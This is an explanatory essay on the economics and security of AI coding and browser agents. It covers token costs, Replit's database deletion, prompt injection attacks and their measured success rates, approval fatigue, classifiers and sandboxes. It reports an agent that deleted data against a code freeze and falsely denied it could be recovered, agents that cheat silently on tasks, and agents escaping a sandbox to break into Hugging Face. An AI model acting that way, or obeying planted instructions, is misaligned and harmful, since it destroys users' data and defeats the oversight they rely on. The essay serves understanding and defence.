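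Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. In a standard production model with that elasticity and equal initial weights, doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The bottlenecks include review, deciding what to build and finding users, so the gap reflects more than supervision.

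### Testing instead of reading

Luu proposed removing the review bottleneck. He had spent a decade at Centaur, a processor company that did not review code by default and had almost no handwritten tests. Roughly 20 designers worked with about as many test engineers, while about 1,000 machines continually generated and ran randomized tests on the designers' work. By his account, users encountered fewer than one significant bug a year. Luu was therefore comfortable shipping agent-written code that nobody had read, as long as it was tested heavily enough.

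This changes the inequality, because a good test system takes a lot of work to build but can check any number of changes. But it doesn't remove the need for skilled people. Luu found that agents wrote poor tests unless someone directed them closely, and the compiler engineer Em Chu described the usual standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Randomized testers written by agents often found serious bugs within minutes but missed basic cases. Luu had not managed to build a loop that kept improving software without outside feedback, such as occasional human corrections or support tickets. Centaur had put about 55% of its effort into testing, which few software companies do.

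Agents could save Luu a lot of time even when they were wrong. He let them work for a few days on a data analysis that he thought would once have taken about two days, and he spent around five minutes correcting them. Every part he checked was wrong unless he had already corrected it, but the final result was acceptable. This depended on his recognizing the errors quickly, which Ptacek's critics doubted a tired reviewer could do.

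### What long conversations cost

In his July 2025 post against agents, Utkarsh Kanwat also pointed to token costs. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program around it resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the first call sends k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk. The total over n turns is k × n(n + 1)/2, which roughly quadruples when the conversation doubles in length.

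With 5,000 new tokens per turn, 100 turns use about 25 million input tokens. At $3 per million, the price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models in 2025, they cost $76, within Kanwat's estimate of $50 to $100. Sending each token only once would cost $1.50.

Kanwat's calculation leaves out caching, which providers already offered. With caching, the provider stores its processing of the earlier conversation and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for reused tokens and 25% extra to store new ones.

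| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 million | $19 | $3 |
| 100 | 25 million | $76 | $9 |
| 200 | 101 million | $302 | $34 |

Caching makes the 100-turn conversation about eight times cheaper, but doubling its length still multiplies the cost by 3.6. Many coding agents avoid this quadratic growth by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary, which limits how much they resend. If the conversation never exceeds 100,000 tokens, 100 turns cost at most $27 even without caching, and each further turn adds no more than 30 cents.

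Better tools did not lead people to spend less. The same 100 turns cost $126 without caching and about $16 with it, at the $5 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. When Luu had GPT-5.5 optimize the same piece of code 50 times, a run cost $24 on average, but the first run cost $23 and the second $58. One of his acquaintances, whose employer had an unlimited plan, left Codex on what looked like a small task and asked it a few days later how much it had spent. Its first estimate was $60 million and its second was $200,000.

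At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier figure. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, though a company running its own models doesn't pay those prices. For a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour, $856 a month pays for itself if it saves nine hours. A product that charges users $20 a month could not cover the same bill for each user, and Kanwat had this kind of business in mind when he warned about thousands of users.

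### Kanwat's business predictions

Kanwat predicted that venture-funded startups selling "fully autonomous" agents would be the first to run into these costs in 2025. He expected adoption to stagnate for established software companies that added agents to existing products, and thought the winners would build narrow tools that left people in control.

Cognition and Replit, two of the most prominent startups selling autonomous coding agents, had not struggled by the end of 2025, although Kanwat had predicted that these companies would struggle first. In September 2025, Cognition raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $10.2 billion, and Replit raised $250 million at $3 billion. The funding does not show that either company earned more from its agents than it spent running them, so Kanwat could still have been right about the costs.

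Both companies had also adapted in ways that fit his reasoning. Replit had begun charging by how much work its agent did, which passed the cost of long tasks on to customers. Cognition bought Windsurf, a code editor in which developers work alongside the model, the same month Kanwat published his post.

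## Security and destructive mistakes

Two months before Replit raised $250 million, its agent deleted a customer's database. One Hacker News commenter called it malpractice to give a language model that kind of access. Arguments about access often conflate two dangers. An agent can do damage by mistake, using permissions its user gave it, or an outsider can steer it by planting instructions in something it reads. The Replit deletion was a mistake, since nobody attacked the agent. The two dangers need different remedies, because a backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo the theft of a password.

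### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and that he could not recover the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state.

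The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. According to the technology site The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide described the feature and mentioned that it also reversed database changes. The agent's confident answer about Replit's own product had been false. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such answers.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback system. It also started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent while preventing it from changing anything.

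### Who was to blame

Hacker News discussed the case in two threads that month, *Replit AI deletes entire database during code freeze, then lies about it* and *Vibe coding service Replit deleted production database, faked data, told fibs*. Some commenters blamed Lemkin alone for letting a model work directly on live data. Others blamed Replit for advertising that people could build and release apps without understanding how they worked. They quoted Masad's January 2025 remark, "We don’t care about professional coders anymore". A defender replied that Masad was describing a change of customers, not saying that programmers were unnecessary. But if Replit sells to people who can't program, it can hardly expect them to take the precautions a programmer would.

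A third group blamed missing safeguards. One commenter, who had built a product with similar tools, was amazed that they did not force users to keep agents away from live data. Replit's changes suggest the company partly agreed. Safe defaults also address the complaint about marketing, since they protect users who don't know what to ask for.

Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. Commenters who had read Lemkin's posts suggested a plausible cause: some tests were failing, so the agent reran a script that changes the database's structure, and the script wiped the tables. Some readers doubted the whole story. One called it a hoax, and another asked what a code freeze could mean for a man working alone on an app about a week old. The Stack also questioned calling a quickly built test project "production", and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact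 prompts.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

Lemkin's code freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent. One commenter noticed that many readers had assumed Replit had a real code-freeze feature that the agent had bypassed. Text in the context window changes how likely each output is, but it can't rule any of them out.

A database server, by contrast, checks the permissions of the account behind every command. If the agent's account can only read, the server rejects any command to delete data, whatever the model writes. If the agent works on a separate copy of the database, the worst it can do is destroy that copy. According to a commenter, Lemkin eventually chose to use a separate copy. Backups limit the loss if these measures fail, as long as the agent cannot delete the backups too.

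A skeptic of this distinction pointed out that telling a person not to press a red button doesn't physically stop them either. That is why companies also restrict their employees' access.

Access controls are harder to apply when the agent's job is to change the data. One commenter who had used coding agents for a month found them especially bad at changing the structure of a database. They often left it in a state that required a reset, despite instructions never to reset it. Blocking particular commands gives limited protection, because an agent can usually find another command that does the same thing. For example, Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open certain private files, but Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, described a test in which its model read one through the command line.

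### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow instructions planted in something it reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. The user may never see these instructions. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs a website visitor's input as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, concluded that there is "no rigorous way to separate instructions from data".

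Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by labeling outside text and training the model to distrust it. But they can't train the model to ignore every instruction in that text, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. For example, an agent using GitHub's official connector could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. Anyone could file a bug report to try to make the agent publish the private code. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, but an agent that can't send data out can still obey an instruction to delete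 files.

Willison distrusted products that claimed to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he called a failing grade in web security. A 5% failure rate is more serious for attacks than for an agent's random mistakes, because only some mistakes do damage, while an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

### Claude's computer use and Claude for Chrome

Anthropic warned about prompt injection when it released Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024. *Developing a computer use model* called the feature "slow and often error-prone" and reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people usually score 70–75%. While Anthropic's staff were filming a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage. Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the documentation advised developers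 to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

Most of the Hacker News thread *Computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* was about other topics, such as model names and coding ability, but one commenter thought a viral story about Claude accidentally deleting something important was guaranteed. The Replit story nine months later matched this prediction quite closely, since The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent was running on Claude models. Another commenter asked how long it would take for someone to trick Claude into entering personal or medical information on an attacker's website. Three days after the launch, Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, described a worse attack, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger built a web page that got Claude to download and run a program that gave him control of the computer.

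Anthropic was more cautious with its browser extension, which it first offered to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests of 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios, of which 23.6% succeeded without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a request from the user's employer led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. The safeguards stopped that attack and cut the success rate on a small set of browser-specific tricks from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic blocked financial sites and advised users to avoid legal and medical ones.

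Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In the August thread, *Claude for Chrome*, a commenter thought it safer to leave a credit card lying around with the PIN etched into it. The 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that worked, not the share of web pages that would hijack the browser. But anyone who can put text on a page can attempt an attack. If each attempt succeeded independently 11.2% of the time, ten attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

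Another commenter complained that the industry was "throwing out decades of security research" to spare people from writing their own emails. A reply said the benefit was not trivial because email takes up about a quarter of an office worker's time. Others credited Anthropic for publishing its numbers and suspected that competing products had the same weakness. One compared a browser agent to a random person with access to critical systems, a risk that companies already manage. Someone replied that no person would send money to a stranger because invisible text on a web page said to.

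One commenter asked why Anthropic didn't use a model to look for attacks in web pages and to check whether the agent's planned actions matched the user's request. Another replied that attackers could write text to fool the checking model too. Anthropic later built both kinds of check, and they worked much better than this reply suggested.

### Sandboxes, permissions and confirmation

Programmers who used agents daily mostly accepted that the danger was real and took precautions. They ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage. They gave them narrow permissions and required confirmation before risky actions, as Kanwat did with his database agent. Anthropic's first computer-use demo ran in a container, a common kind of sandbox.

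These precautions protect against mistakes and attacks to different degrees:

| Precaution | If the agent makes a mistake | If an attacker steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Prevents deletion | Attacker can still steal what the agent can read |
| Separate copy of the data | Limits damage to the copy | Attacker can still steal the copy |
| Backups | Restore deleted data | Cannot undo a theft |
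| No way to send data out | Prevents accidental leaks | Prevents theft but not deletion |
| Human confirmation | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the person recognizes the attack |

A sandbox protects the computer but not the accounts that an agent uses from inside it. Commenters on Claude for Chrome suggested a separate browser or private browsing mode, but an agent that isn't logged in can't answer the user's email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

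Confirmation prompts work only if people read what they approve. In the computer-use thread, one commenter proposed that Claude should place the mouse pointer and ask before each click, and another answered that people would "mostly just rubber-stamp it". A commenter on the Replit case recalled that Windows Vista asked for permission so often that most users approved everything.

Anthropic later measured this habit. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are harmless. So the company hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

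A classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to be careful than someone with real data at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote, but these facts don't easily explain so large a gap. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval but noted that it let through 11% of the commands.

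People do pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. Asking only about important decisions therefore seems to work better than asking about every step, and it takes less of the human time that makes supervision expensive. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

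### Attack rates in 2026

Models became much harder to hijack during 2026, although early results varied with the task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight of them, so attacks evidently succeeded quickly on some tasks and almost never on others.

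Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its safety report on the model, identified prompt injection as the area where agent safety had improved most. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

By the time Anthropic opened its browser extension to all paying users in 2026, it had retired its original test because none of the attacks in it worked any more. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a harder test that uses attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 3.8% succeeded against Opus 5. The safeguards of November 2025 reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%, so most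 of the progress came afterwards. With the new checks on web pages and actions, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% worked with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The firm left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its review system soon afterwards. Because repetitions of the same scenario aren't separate tests, the true share of scenarios that would work against the Claude models could still be as high as 4%, even with no successes in 72 scenarios.

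Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that a check on the agent's actions could stop a malicious software package with ordinary-looking setup instructions, because installing it would match the user's request. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, though he hoped to be wrong.

Researchers also kept finding ways to get data out of finished products. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Cowork agent could leak files through Anthropic's own servers, which were on the agent's list of permitted sites. In July another researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it opened. Anthropic stopped this by preventing Claude's web tool from following links found in the pages it had fetched. A fixed rule like this does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, but it works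 only if its designers have found every way data can leak.

### Cheating without an attacker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers both mistakes and attacks. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

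OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test involves no attacker, so these figures do not measure how easily an outsider could hijack each agent. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that Gray Swan tests prompt injection separately. A low cheating score should therefore reassure someone worried about another Replit deletion more than someone worried about stolen email.

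Cheating can still become a security problem for other people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody had planted instructions for them to follow. The incident also weakens the practitioners' case for relying on sandboxes, because a capable agent may try to escape if its task seems to require it.

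### Agents with connected accounts

The strongest protection against data theft also makes a personal assistant much less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because it uses fixed rules that an attacker cannot bypass by manipulating the model. He added that its existence implied ChatGPT's default settings did not fully protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at higher risk and was "not meant for everyone", since it made the product less useful.

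In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots depend on the kind of access that Lockdown Mode restricts. Fortune reported that month that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. A Dot connected to an email account has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because it can read private messages, receive text from strangers and send messages out. Users can limit the damage by not connecting their most sensitive accounts.

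An attack that rarely succeeds can still compromise many accounts if enough people use agents. If a million agents read a malicious message and 0.3% of them followed it, the attacker would control 3,000 accounts. A provider can block an attack for all its users at once, but only after someone notices it.
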